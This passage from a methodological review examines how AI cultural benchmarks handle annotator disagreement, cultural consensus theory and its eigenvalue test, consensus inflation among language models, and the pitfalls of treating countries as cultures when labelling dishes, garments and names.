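Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.551, which indicates moderate agreement. The example in the instructions offered the options "Arabic, Senegalese, Algerian, Afghan, South Sudanese". Most Algerians speak Arabic, so an annotator who chooses "Arabic" and one who chooses "Algerian" may have seen the same thing in the picture. This overlap could even reverse a result. If the prompt was in Arabic and asked for an Algerian, the label "Arabic" would mean the generator had followed the prompt's language, while "Algerian" would mean it had followed the prompt's meaning.

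Annotators had to choose exactly one culture, even if they were unsure. They might therefore have disagreed because the options overlapped, because they didn't know how Algerians differ from their neighbours, or because they were guessing, and kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes. CulturalBench avoided this by letting people tick several options or say that they didn't know.

Holtermann and colleagues offer similar explanations. Cultures don't follow national borders, the annotators knew some options better than others, and nobody controlled how similar the random options were. They consider the labels good enough for their purpose because pairs of annotators agreed more often on the two answers that mattered to the study (0.54 to 0.77) than on the random ones (0.25 to 0.38). That is reasonable for comparing language with meaning, but the labels are much weaker as a record of the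 culture in each picture, since the study covers 171 cultures and its three annotators came from three of them.

### What filtering removes

Many benchmark makers discard items that annotators disagree on without investigating why they disagree. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of image pairs that differ in one socially meaningful detail. In one image, for example, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four fish, which is offensive because "four" sounds like "death" in Japanese. In the other, the plate has three fish, which has no special meaning. Three annotators from the relevant country judged whether each image was appropriate, inappropriate or neutral.

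The researchers kept 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs, or about 39%. They kept a pair only if both images matched their descriptions reasonably well, a majority agreed on the labels, the annotators confirmed that both images concerned the same norm, and the two labels differed. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people disagreed about norms, since a badly drawn image could also rule out a pair.

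Yerukola and colleagues had good reasons to be strict. Models had written the descriptions and generated most of the images, so somebody had to catch the errors and stereotypes. The annotators could also overturn the label that the researchers had intended. To qualify, they had to match the known answers on at least four of five clear-cut pairs. This test screens out careless workers, but it could also screen out someone who knows a custom and sees it differently from the researchers.

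The majority rule can keep many contested items because, with three annotators and three possible labels, it removes an item only if all three choose different labels. Suppose 60% of a country's people consider a gesture inappropriate and 40% consider it neutral. Any three of them will produce a majority, which will be "inappropriate" 65% of the time and "neutral" 35% of the time. The stored label will look the same as a unanimous one.

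In XL-SafetyBench, which has a stricter rule, Choi and colleagues dropped every candidate that either of a country's two annotators rejected as invalid. The annotators checked how well each item was made, such as whether a native speaker might say it and whether its places and prices were right. The researchers wanted people to correct the stereotypes typical of model-written text. A veto suits such checks because one person who notices a wrong price is usually right.

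Contested customs were more likely to drop out at the next step. The researchers ranked the customs by each annotator's ratings of offensiveness, where 1 meant people weren't sensitive about a custom or no longer observed it. They then averaged the two annotators' rankings and kept only the top customs in each category, 20 per country out of as many as 95 candidates. Just one of the 200 selected customs had received a 1 or 2 from either annotator, so a taboo that older people take seriously and younger people ignore would have had little chance of being selected.

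This leaves a clean test of whether models notice taboos that most people in a country recognise. But the test can't measure how models handle customs that people in the same country disagree about, so a model loses no points for presenting every custom as settled.

Filtering also makes agreement look higher than it was. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted norms into universal ones, such as the ban on torture, and culture-specific ones, such as not sticking chopsticks upright in rice. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 proposed labels, and the researchers kept the 3,323 that at least two annotators confirmed. Among those, the vote was unanimous for 93% of the universal norms and for at least 98.6% of the specific norms in every region. But when two annotators labelled 100 of the remaining norms from scratch, kappa was 0.78, which means they agreed on about 89 of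 them if both used the two labels about equally often. The researchers publish all three votes for every norm they kept, so others can find the split decisions. They leave out the 1,022 norms they discarded, which probably include many more split decisions.

As with shared dishes, a unanimous vote within one country doesn't show that a norm is exclusive to that country. Liang and colleagues attribute the chopstick norm to Chinese dining etiquette, but people in Japan avoid the same gesture.

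### From noise to information

For decades, researchers who labelled language data assumed that every item had one correct label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes how this changed. When experts labelled data for narrow tasks such as finding names in a text, researchers treated disagreement as error. Researchers later hired large numbers of crowd workers and turned to subjects such as hate speech, where disagreement was harder to dismiss as error.

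In 2015 Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity. Their "Triangle of Reference" identifies three sources of disagreement: the instructions, the material and the annotator. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives examples of the first two. Annotators could label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided …" as a place or a government unless the instructions specify which. Whether a slur is hate speech may depend on who wrote it, because some groups have reclaimed words that others use against them. The third source covers annotators' attitudes as well as their background knowledge, which *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) mentions explicitly. Separating attitudes from knowledge helps with cultural labels, because people can be wrong about where a dish comes from but can hardly be wrong about whether a gift would offend them.

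According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people still disagreed about whether one sentence implies another even as more ratings were collected, and that noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement. In 2022 Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to errors such as misreading the instructions. Supporters of a movement called perspectivism went further and asked for methods that keep annotators' different answers instead of reducing them to one label. The Learning with Disagreements competitions score models on how closely they predict the whole spread of people's answers.

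Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to separate legitimate disagreement from error. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI models' replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Error is likely to explain a larger share of disagreements about questions of fact, such as where a dish originated. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a statistical method that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to filter out noise while keeping disagreements between groups. The method can only preserve differences between groups that were recorded in the data.

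Members of the same group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is about reclaimed language, objects to comparing insiders with outsiders as if all insiders thought alike. *Beyond Consensus* warns against predicting a person's answer from their group. The warning also applies to Voir Dire, which replaces one pooled label with an American and a Chinese label but still pools everyone within each country.

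Researchers disagree on whether to reduce this variation. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining annotators who make errors, and writing clearer instructions or better answer categories where answers depend on personal values or assumptions. Xu and colleagues think that genuine variation can't be eliminated and should be protected for its own sake. Each position fits some cultural labels. Clearer instructions would stop one annotator from answering about a dish's origin while another answers about where people eat it. But they wouldn't make two annotators agree on whether leaving food on the plate is rude, unless the instructions specified the answer.

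When a single decision is unavoidable, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue one ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. Many researchers still publish only the final decision. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) had four people from different backgrounds score what agreeing with various political and social statements reveals about a person's cultural values. The possible scores were −2, −1, +1 and +2. On three of the six value dimensions, two annotators differed by more than a point on average. Negru and colleagues call these differing perspectives "equally valid", then reduce them to a median. If two annotators chose −1 and the other two chose +1, the median would be 0, which is not one of the possible scores.

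## How can a designer tell whether a group shares one answer?

Taking the median of four scores makes sense if all four annotators are estimating the same answer with different amounts of error, but it makes little sense if two of them are estimating a different answer. Anthropologists met this problem long before benchmark makers did, because someone studying an unfamiliar society often knows neither the right answers nor which informants to trust. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a way to estimate both at once and to check whether there is a single set of answers to estimate, which became known as cultural consensus theory. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to working out the answer key to a test while grading the test takers.

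### Grading a test without the answers

The original model makes three assumptions.

- **Common truth:** every question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group.
- **Independence:** people answer without influencing one another.
- **Equal difficulty:** each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

That chance is the person's competence, D, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who doesn't know an answer guesses. On a yes-or-no question, two people i and j both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The expected share of matching answers, M, is therefore

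M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / 2

which rearranges to

DᵢDⱼ = 2M − 1

With L options instead of two, the right-hand side is (LM − 1) / (L − 1). So the observed agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, estimates the product of their competences without anyone needing to know the correct answers.

Three people are enough to work out each person's competence from the products. Suppose the corrected agreement is 0.72 between Ana and Ben, 0.45 between Ana and Cem, and 0.40 between Ben and Cem. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's must then be 0.8 and Cem's 0.5. Six people form 15 pairs, which gives 15 equations for six unknowns, and real answers rarely satisfy them all. Romney and colleagues put the corrected figures in an agreement matrix, which has a row and a column for each person, and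 use factor analysis to find the competences whose products come closest to those figures.

The last step is the answer key. For yes-or-no questions, each person's vote gets the weight

ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)]

and the side with the larger total wins. A competence of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.9, a competence of 0.5 gives 1.1, and someone who only guesses gets zero.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The weighted votes gave the right answer to 39 questions. With only four of the students, two of them weak, the method still got 37 right. On one question, the best of the four (competence 0.91) disagreed with the other three, and the weighted vote was almost exactly tied.

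A designer needs fewer people when those people know more. Nine people with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence, but with an average competence of 0.5 it takes 23. CulturalBench and BLEnD use five people per question, which is enough to reach that standard only if their average competence is about 0.85 or higher.

Individual scores need more caution. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* notes that many uses of competence scores assume the differences between people are real. But if everyone had a competence of 0.7, lucky and unlucky guesses alone would give their scores on an eight-question test a standard deviation of about 0.25.

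### The three-to-one rule

The method produces an answer key even when the group doesn't share one. A designer can check whether the group shares a key by looking at the eigenvalues of the agreement matrix, which add up to the number of people. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one underlying pattern accounts for. If everyone draws on the same key and differs only in competence, one pattern should account for most of the agreement and the rest should be noise.

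Romney and colleagues wanted the first eigenvalue to be "several times" as large as the second, and everyone to be positively related to the first pattern. Among the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5. Later researchers used a ratio of at least three to one as the rule. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* applied it to the answers that 135 traditional birth attendants and lay women gave to 234 questions, and *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applied it to beliefs about food.

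One example of the check uses data from a Guatemalan town, where Weller had asked people which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. For contagion, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and the model could classify every disease with near certainty. For hot and cold remedies, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20% of the variation, and 11 of the 23 informants were negatively related to the first.

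A ratio below three may mean that a group has more than one correct answer, which is how *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* interprets it, or that the group has no shared answer at all. To check whether the remedies data contained two cultures, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 positively related informants separately, and the ratio was no better (24% to 22%). They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had treated such beliefs as a standard part of Latin American culture. A benchmark maker who got a similar result for a set of dishes should consider dropping the question before looking for subcultures.

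### One key or two camps?

Suppose six people in Uzbekistan answer the question "Is this one of our national dishes?" for eight dishes.

| | Plov | Samsa | Borscht | Pelmeni | Olivier salad | Vinegret | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
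| D | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| E | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| F | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Any two of the first five people agree on six of the eight dishes, so M is 0.75 and corrected agreement is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Each of them agrees with F on five dishes, which gives 0.25. Competences of 0.71 for A to E and 0.35 for F reproduce these figures to within rounding (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5 and 0.71 × 0.35 ≈ 0.25). With 1s on the diagonal of the matrix, because everyone agrees with themselves, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.15 and 0.85. Their ratio is 3.7, so the group passes. The answer key is yes for plov and samsa and no for everything else, and F's vote has less than half the weight of anyone else's.

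Now suppose that A, B, C and D say yes only to plov and samsa, while E and F also say yes to borscht, pelmeni, Olivier salad and vinegret, which they grew up eating. Everyone answers carefully, and people within each camp agree on everything. Across the camps they agree on four dishes out of eight, which is what we would expect from guessing, so their corrected agreement is zero. The single-key model gives A to D a competence of 1 and E and F a competence of 0. It treats E and F as if they were guessing, even though they have a consistent view of their national cuisine, and their votes have no effect on the answer key.

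The eigenvalue ratio at least indicates a problem here, because it falls to 2. But if the camps differ only on borscht and pelmeni, the ratio goes back up and the problem is easy to miss.

| | One shared key | Two camps, four disputed dishes | Two camps, two disputed dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest eigenvalues | 3.15 and 0.85 | 4 and 2 | 4.73 and 1.27 |
| Ratio | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Competence of A to D | 0.71 | 1 | 0.98 |
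| Competence of E | 0.71 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Competence of F | 0.35 | 0 | 0.61 |

To one decimal place, the ratio in the last column is the same as the ratio for one shared key. E and F now look like ordinary members who know a bit less about national dishes. Their perfect agreement with each other distinguishes them, since the model predicts a corrected agreement of only 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37. It is sensible to report the typical size of such gaps between observed and predicted agreement alongside the ratio, as the Kiribati study does.

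The three-to-one rule can also miss a small camp that disagrees with the majority about many dishes. If two camps agree perfectly within themselves and only at chance level with each other, the two largest eigenvalues equal the sizes of the camps. With sixteen people in one camp and four in the other, the ratio is 4, so the group still meets the rule for a single culture even though a fifth of its members disagree with the rest about half the dishes.

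Giving dissenters less weight is reasonable for some questions. Someone who disagrees with all the other cooks about how long to simmer plov probably knows less about plov. But a person who doesn't regard borscht as a national dish isn't ignorant of anything, and if emblems depend on what people think, that person's opinion counts as much as anyone else's. For emblems, the unweighted share of people who say yes is therefore a better label than the weighted vote, even in a group that passes the test.

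### Models with several answer keys

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, describe a model that allows several answer keys, assigns each respondent to one, and measures competence against that key only. With two keys, the model could put A to D in one group and E and F in another, and all six would count as fully competent. The model is for answers on a continuous scale, such as ratings. Anders and Batchelder published a version for yes-or-no answers in 2012.

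The designer has to choose the number of keys. Anders and colleagues recommend fitting the model with several numbers of keys, simulating answers from each fitted version, and keeping the smallest number that reproduces the eigenvalues of the real data. They tested this on artificial data from three cultures with 20 members each. The model did not reproduce the eigenvalues with one or two keys. With three, it did, and it put every respondent in the right group. It also reproduced them with four keys, but left the fourth group empty.

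In their simulations, the model could recover cultures with as few as six members if there were 30 questions. Cultures in real data may be harder to find. Anders and colleagues warn that an additional culture may not show up in the eigenvalues if it is much smaller than the largest one or has a very similar answer key. Six respondents and eight dishes would be far too few for a reliable result.

The model also requires everyone to belong to exactly one camp. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, in *When there is more than one answer key*, treat how much a person draws on different cultural models as a separate question, since people learn from family, school and their own experience. Someone in Tashkent might count borscht as a national dish because of a grandmother's cooking and reject Olivier salad because of a schoolbook.

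### Language models that agree too much

Pothugunta and Lalor (*Carefully Considering Culture*, 2026) applied the theory to language models. They used the World Values Survey, so the results concern values and experiences rather than dishes or garments. They compared people's answers in ten countries with those of ten models, none newer than 2025, in 12 domains such as corruption, religion and migration. They classed five of the countries (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) as "single-culture" because two people picked at random there usually belong to the same ethnic group, and the other five (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States) as "multi-culture".

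Each model answered every question under six prompts, most of them variations on "How would someone from this country answer?" That gave 60 sets of answers per country. Pothugunta and Lalor then fitted one consensus model to the people's answers and another to the language models' answers, and used two measures to compare the consensus models.

Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding to the survey's scale:

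CC = (number of matching consensus answers) / (number of questions)

The difference in variance compares how strongly each group agrees internally. VE is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is the share of the variation that the first pattern explains:

ΔVE = VE(models) − VE(people)

A positive value means that the models agree with one another more than the people do.

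| Domain | CC, single-culture | CC, multi-culture | ΔVE, single-culture | ΔVE, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.305 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.150 | +0.202 |

On corruption and religious values, the models mostly reached the same consensus answers as the people but agreed with one another more than the people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. A researcher who checked only the typical answer would approve of these models, even though they reproduce too little of the disagreement among real Mexicans or Germans. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another too much, but their consensus answers usually differed from the people's.

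The models fell furthest short of people's agreement on happiness, at least in the single-culture countries. The survey's happiness questions include how often the respondent's family had gone without enough food, cash income or medicine in the past year. These questions are about a household's circumstances, and a Greek family's answer isn't right or wrong by the standards of Greek culture. Strong agreement among respondents may only show that most of them had enough to eat. The low scores are still evidence that the models answer such questions badly, but the questions hardly test a shared body of knowledge.

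The inflation on corruption and religion probably has more than one cause. The survey asked people for their own views, whereas most of the prompts asked a model how someone from the country would answer. Sixty Germans guessing the typical German answer would also agree more than sixty Germans giving their own opinions. The 60 sets of answers also came from only ten models, several of them closely related, with randomness switched off. A model that gives nearly the same answers under six wordings counts as six respondents who agree, which violates the assumption that respondents answer independently.

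The eigenvalue ratio can't detect this violation, because copied answers raise it. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), one language model responded to 310 dilemmas as four personas from each of 20 countries. All 20 panels passed the three-to-one test, with a median ratio of about 23. The paper takes this as evidence that the four personas share one consensus. That is a fair description of the personas, but because one model produced all four, their agreement can't count as four independent reports about a country.

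The measures are also fairly coarse. Rounding treats consensus answers of 2.6 and 3.4 as the same but 2.4 and 2.6 as different, which Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge is a shortcut. They also measure agreement by correlation, which ignores overall levels. If one person rates the state 4 for corruption, local officials 3 and journalists 2, and another rates them 3, 2 and 1, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they disagree about how corrupt each one is.

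In another test, Pothugunta and Lalor calculated competence scores for the human respondents and the models together. The models scored higher than the average person in some domains. Pothugunta and Lalor rightly warn against treating this as evidence of greater cultural knowledge. A respondent who always gives the most common answer will score high, although hardly any real person answers that way.

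### What the method would need for dishes and garments

To apply the theory to items, a designer needs each person's answers to the same list of questions, because the method compares people across many items. The designer therefore can't use a benchmark that publishes only majority labels, or one where different people judged each dish.

The questions should all concern the same relation between item and culture. If a list mixes "Did this dish originate here?" with "Do people here eat this often?", someone may know a lot about one and little about the other, so a single competence score would be meaningless. The list also needs variety. If it contains only famous national dishes, everyone will say yes to everything, and Pothugunta and Lalor note that the model can't estimate differences in competence when answers are perfectly uniform. A good list would include items that members of the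 culture have named, items they share with neighbouring cultures, and some that are clearly foreign.

People should answer alone, without web searches or a model's suggestions, and the designer should keep all the answers, including those on disputed items. Recording each person's region, age and first language would also help. The Kiribati researchers analyzed the whole sample, then urban and rural respondents separately, which can reveal a subgroup with different answers that the overall ratio doesn't show. For an average competence of 0.5, each group would need more than 20 people.

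Suppose 40 people in Ukraine and 40 in Poland judge 60 dishes by answering "Do people here regard this as one of our national dishes?", and the designer analyzes each country separately. If both groups pass and both answer keys include borscht, it counts as a national dish in both countries without contradiction. If the designer instead analyzed all 80 people together, the two countries might look like two camps, much as the American and Chinese pools in Voir Dire would.

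### Consensus about a false origin

One of the 40 general-knowledge statements was that an actor called Burton starred as Spartacus. Kirk Douglas played the role, but most of the students accepted the statement, so the method counted it as true. Romney and colleagues admit that they can never guard against such errors completely. The group easily passed the eigenvalue test, and adding more students with the same mistaken belief would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

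This supports the objection that, when used for cultural labels, the method finds what a group believes and not what is true. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) states that consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct. Anders and colleagues accept the distinction. They contrast forecasting models, which combine everyone's answers to find the ground truth, with their own, which looks for the "cultural truth" within each group.

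The objection holds for a dish's origin. Suppose researchers in Türkiye, Armenia and Azerbaijan each ask 30 people whether dolma was first made in their own country. All three groups could say yes with a ratio of 8 to 1, but at most one of them could be right. Thirty people who learned one story from the same schoolbooks add little evidence beyond the story itself, just like annotators who read the same web article.

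The 2017 paper's own approach also uses people's predictions of how others will answer. This could help if a few food historians in the group know both that the popular story is wrong and that most people believe it, because their predictions would distinguish them from people who are confused. It can't help if nobody in the group knows the true origin.

If the researchers asked instead whether dolma is one of the country's national dishes, all three groups could correctly say yes. This label is supposed to record what the group believes, so the objection doesn't apply as long as the label states whose belief it is. A yes from all three countries would be good evidence that dolma is an emblem in each of them, but it wouldn't show who made it first.

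## What do cultural labels assume about who belongs?

To find out whether dolma is a national dish in Türkiye, Armenia or Azerbaijan, researchers have to decide who counts as a member of each, and their decision affects the label. If they sort people by country, a Kurdish cook in Diyarbakır would count towards Türkiye, but an Armenian family in Beirut that has made dolma for four generations wouldn't count towards any of the three.

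A label such as "Armenia" can rest on five assumptions: that a country is a culture, that cultures have sharp boundaries, that one member can speak for the rest, that a person belongs to only one culture, and that belonging doesn't change. Few benchmark makers would defend any of these outright. They adopt them by using a format that usually has a single country field, which a few people fill in once.

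### A country as a culture

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 on language technology and culture. They found that 36% used nationality to mark the boundaries between cultures. They also recorded the weaknesses that researchers admitted in their own work. The most common was covering too few cultures (40%), while 28% mentioned missing the variation within groups and 12% mentioned using data that stayed fixed while cultures changed. These figures count only admitted weaknesses, so the problems may be more common.

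AlKhamissi and colleagues checked each benchmark in their review for six limitations themselves. They count 20 benchmarks, though their results table has 21 rows.

| Limitation | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The material comes from platforms with mostly Western, urban, male users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes-or-no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
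| Countries stand for cultures | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as the culture's answer | 6 |
| Questions lack their social and historical context | 4 |

The figure of six for countries is probably too low. It includes BLEnD but leaves out CulturalBench, which sorts its questions by country or region and selects verifiers by nationality, and NormAd, which tests etiquette in 75 countries. The researchers also picked the benchmarks by hand, so the counts don't describe the whole field. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a broader survey of 105 benchmarks, which found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

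Some labels are even broader than a country. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", which poorly describes Arabic speakers in Morocco or Marseille.

Country labels misdescribe minorities most. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of a country's population, and only its members recognise a certain bread. Under CulturalBench's four-vote rule, with verifiers picked at random, the bread would pass less than 1% of the time. The country's label then records what the majority recognises, even if every stored answer is true. A people without a state, such as the Tatars, may have no label.

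### Where one culture stops

Country labels also suggest that cultures lie side by side without overlapping, like the colours on a political map. In *Beyond "Culture"* (1992), Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson argue that anthropology had long taken this view for granted. It leaves out people who live along a border, and the migrant workers, refugees and nomads who cross it. It also hides differences between people who live in the same town.

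Gupta and Ferguson's deeper objection is that unequal connections between people came first and helped to produce the differences that observers later took to be original. People often imagine the reverse, that separate cultures existed first and then came into contact through trade, conquest or migration. One of their examples is the San of the Kalahari, whom many ethnographers had presented as survivors of an ancient and isolated way of life. Historical research suggested that the San had long traded with their neighbours, and that dispossession and poverty had pushed many of them into living as they did. Anthropologists still disagree about how isolated the San were.

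Country labels work especially poorly for peoples divided by a border. The partition of 1947 split Punjab between India and Pakistan, and Punjabis on both sides eat sarson da saag, a dish of mustard greens that is older than the border. If a benchmark offers "India" and "Pakistan" as separate answers, annotators must assign the dish to one country. If annotators in Lahore and Amritsar each choose their own, their answers look like a dispute between two cultures, although they may have inherited the same Punjabi recipe.

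Cultures can differ even when nobody can say exactly where one ends and another begins. The usual breakfasts in Seoul and Lagos, for example, are different. The argument that cultures lack clear borders applies most strongly to labels that separate neighbours.

### Who speaks for whom

In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), Lila Abu-Lughod, an anthropologist who did fieldwork with a Bedouin community in Egypt, objects to general statements about a group. When an anthropologist writes that "the Bedouin" do something, the group's members seem more alike and their lives more orderly than they are, and their customs seem to have no history. The people also seem more different from the anthropologist, who would seldom describe friends at home this way. A benchmark maker with only a few annotators from a group can recruit more, but that wouldn't solve this problem.

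Abu-Lughod proposes writing about particular people instead. An account of one Bedouin man and his three wives could show how they live with polygamy, including their arguments and changes of mind, while a general statement might record only that a community practises it.

A benchmark can only partly follow this advice, because nobody could expect a model to know about one household. But the objection weakens as a statement becomes more specific. Abu-Lughod opposes sentences like "Egyptians eat beans for breakfast." "Four out of five people from Cairo said that beans are a common breakfast" describes only what five people said, so it stays true however many other Egyptians disagree.

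Members of a group can also disagree about who belongs to it. Zhou and colleagues recount an exchange between two Latina high school students. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Lupe was using Spanish to assert that she was Mexican. Patricia rejected the claim, but she too treated Spanish as a sign of being Mexican. A recruiter who required annotators to speak fluent Spanish would be applying Patricia's standard.

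Statements about a culture that benchmark makers collect from the web may come from people outside it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between a habit and its reputation. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", and Americans know and repeat this about Midwesterners. Such a reputation can outlast the habit. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, an image that goes back to the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

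Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems which search text for statements about cultures can learn only stereotypes, by which they mean traits that people comment on. Such traits may be real, but these systems will miss habits that nobody remarks on, and the statements they find are primarily evidence about the people who wrote them. That evidence may be enough to label an item as an emblem of a culture, provided that the label makes clear whose views it describes.

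### One culture each, for ever

Abu-Lughod, whose father was Palestinian and mother American, uses "halfies" for people whose identity is mixed because of parentage, migration or education abroad. Halfies don't fit the usual division between anthropologists who study a culture from outside and the people who belong to it.

The word "belongs" is slightly misleading, because a person can belong to one culture without belonging any less to another. A woman with a Ghanaian mother and a Korean father doesn't become less Korean by celebrating a Ghanaian festival. But if a data field holds only one country, recording her as Korean rules out recording her as Ghanaian. If she grew up in London and has only a British passport, she would be eligible to verify CulturalBench's questions about Britain but not those about Ghana or South Korea, however much her parents taught her.

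Diasporas have this problem on a larger scale. Suppose Armenians in Lebanon cook a dish that people in Yerevan have forgotten. Most Lebanese verifiers won't recognise it, and neither will verifiers in Armenia, so the dish fails verification in both countries even though a whole community eats it.

Belonging also changes over time. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes that Ghana's kente cloth has long used silk that European traders brought from Asia. The traditional dress of Herero women in Namibia is based on the clothes of 19th-century German missionaries. A benchmark maker could reasonably label the dress "Germany" based on where it came from, but would have to label it "Herero" based on whose emblem it is. A rule that accepts only traditions a culture has had from the start would exclude both garments.

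Appiah also discusses the Nok sculptures, made more than 2,000 years ago in what is now Nigeria. Whoever made them couldn't have made them for Nigeria, which didn't exist yet. A museum can still label them "Nigeria" to show where they came from, as long as nobody takes the label to mean the makers' nationality.

Appiah traces many of these mistakes to essentialism, the belief that people who share a label also share something inside them that explains how they behave. In *The Lies That Bind* (2018), he argues that no such inner sameness exists, but that labels still matter because people use them to decide how to live and how to treat others. "Ghanaian" may therefore be a good predictor of who will recognise kente. The mistake is to expect everything else about a person to follow from the label, for example that someone who wears kente at weddings must also hold particular views about religion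 or marriage.

### What the labels are for

The main reply is that nobody can measure unequal treatment without labels. For example, researchers needed country labels to find that GPT-4o placed Korean food in the right country far more often than Azerbaijani food. If they stopped sorting food by country, the gap would still exist, and Azerbaijanis would have a harder time proving it.

Most of the critics accept some version of this. AlKhamissi and colleagues want researchers to keep the nation as one layer among several, alongside local, religious and diasporic ties. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, calls proxies such as country and language useful in practice but warns that they can make cultures look fixed and uniform. It asks researchers to state and justify the proxy they use. Bagheri Nezhad describes proxies as partial views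 of a culture.

Country is an excellent proxy for culture in questions about currency and traffic law, which governments decide. It is a worse proxy for breakfast foods, which may vary by region, and worse still for dietary laws, which depend on religion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many projects should describe their goal as localisation, a term from software development for adapting a product to particular users. Developers who localise a product have to specify what it does and for whom. For a health chatbot, they might find that differences in medical literacy matter more than nationality. A website that offers "Spanish" also leaves out most regional varieties, but its users can at least see what the developers chose to support.

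Acknowledging that country is only a proxy for culture helps only if researchers also change what they claim. A researcher can acknowledge at the end of a paper that countries aren't cultures and still report scores under the heading "Turkish culture". If the test items were ones that five university students in Istanbul recognised, a heading that said so would describe the scores more accurately.

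The argument from unequal treatment also supports more detailed labels than most benchmarks have. Suppose a country's population is four fifths majority and one fifth minority, and a benchmark's questions are split the same way. One model gets 90% of the questions about the majority right and 40% of those about the minority. Another gets 80% of both right. Both models score 80% for the country (for the first, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80), so a researcher who has only country labels can't tell which one does worse on questions about the minority.

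More detailed labels require more annotators and can endanger the people they describe. For example, a list of individuals who belong to a persecuted minority is more dangerous than a list of the dishes that minority eats, which few people could use to cause harm.

### Names as evidence

A benchmark can label a name by culture, just as it can label a dish or a garment. But a name also belongs to a person, so the label easily becomes a label on that person. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, therefore ask researchers to decide whether they are studying names or the people who have them.

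*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studied what models assume from a user's name. A chatbot may learn the name by asking, from a CV, or from a stored earlier conversation. The study used 900 names from 30 countries, treating each country as a culture, and examined how models adapted their suggestions to the user's presumed background. The models made significant assumptions about identity for many of these cultures, and the results varied by country and topic. The paper acknowledges that diasporas and multicultural families complicate the link between a name and a country.

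This study measures what models do with names they associate with a country, so it can succeed even if many people with those names don't belong to the culture in question. Similarly, *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) asked a model for the "likely ethnic or cultural background" of names, and most of the model's answers fitted public information about them. Such answers describe the names and would be much weaker evidence about any particular person.

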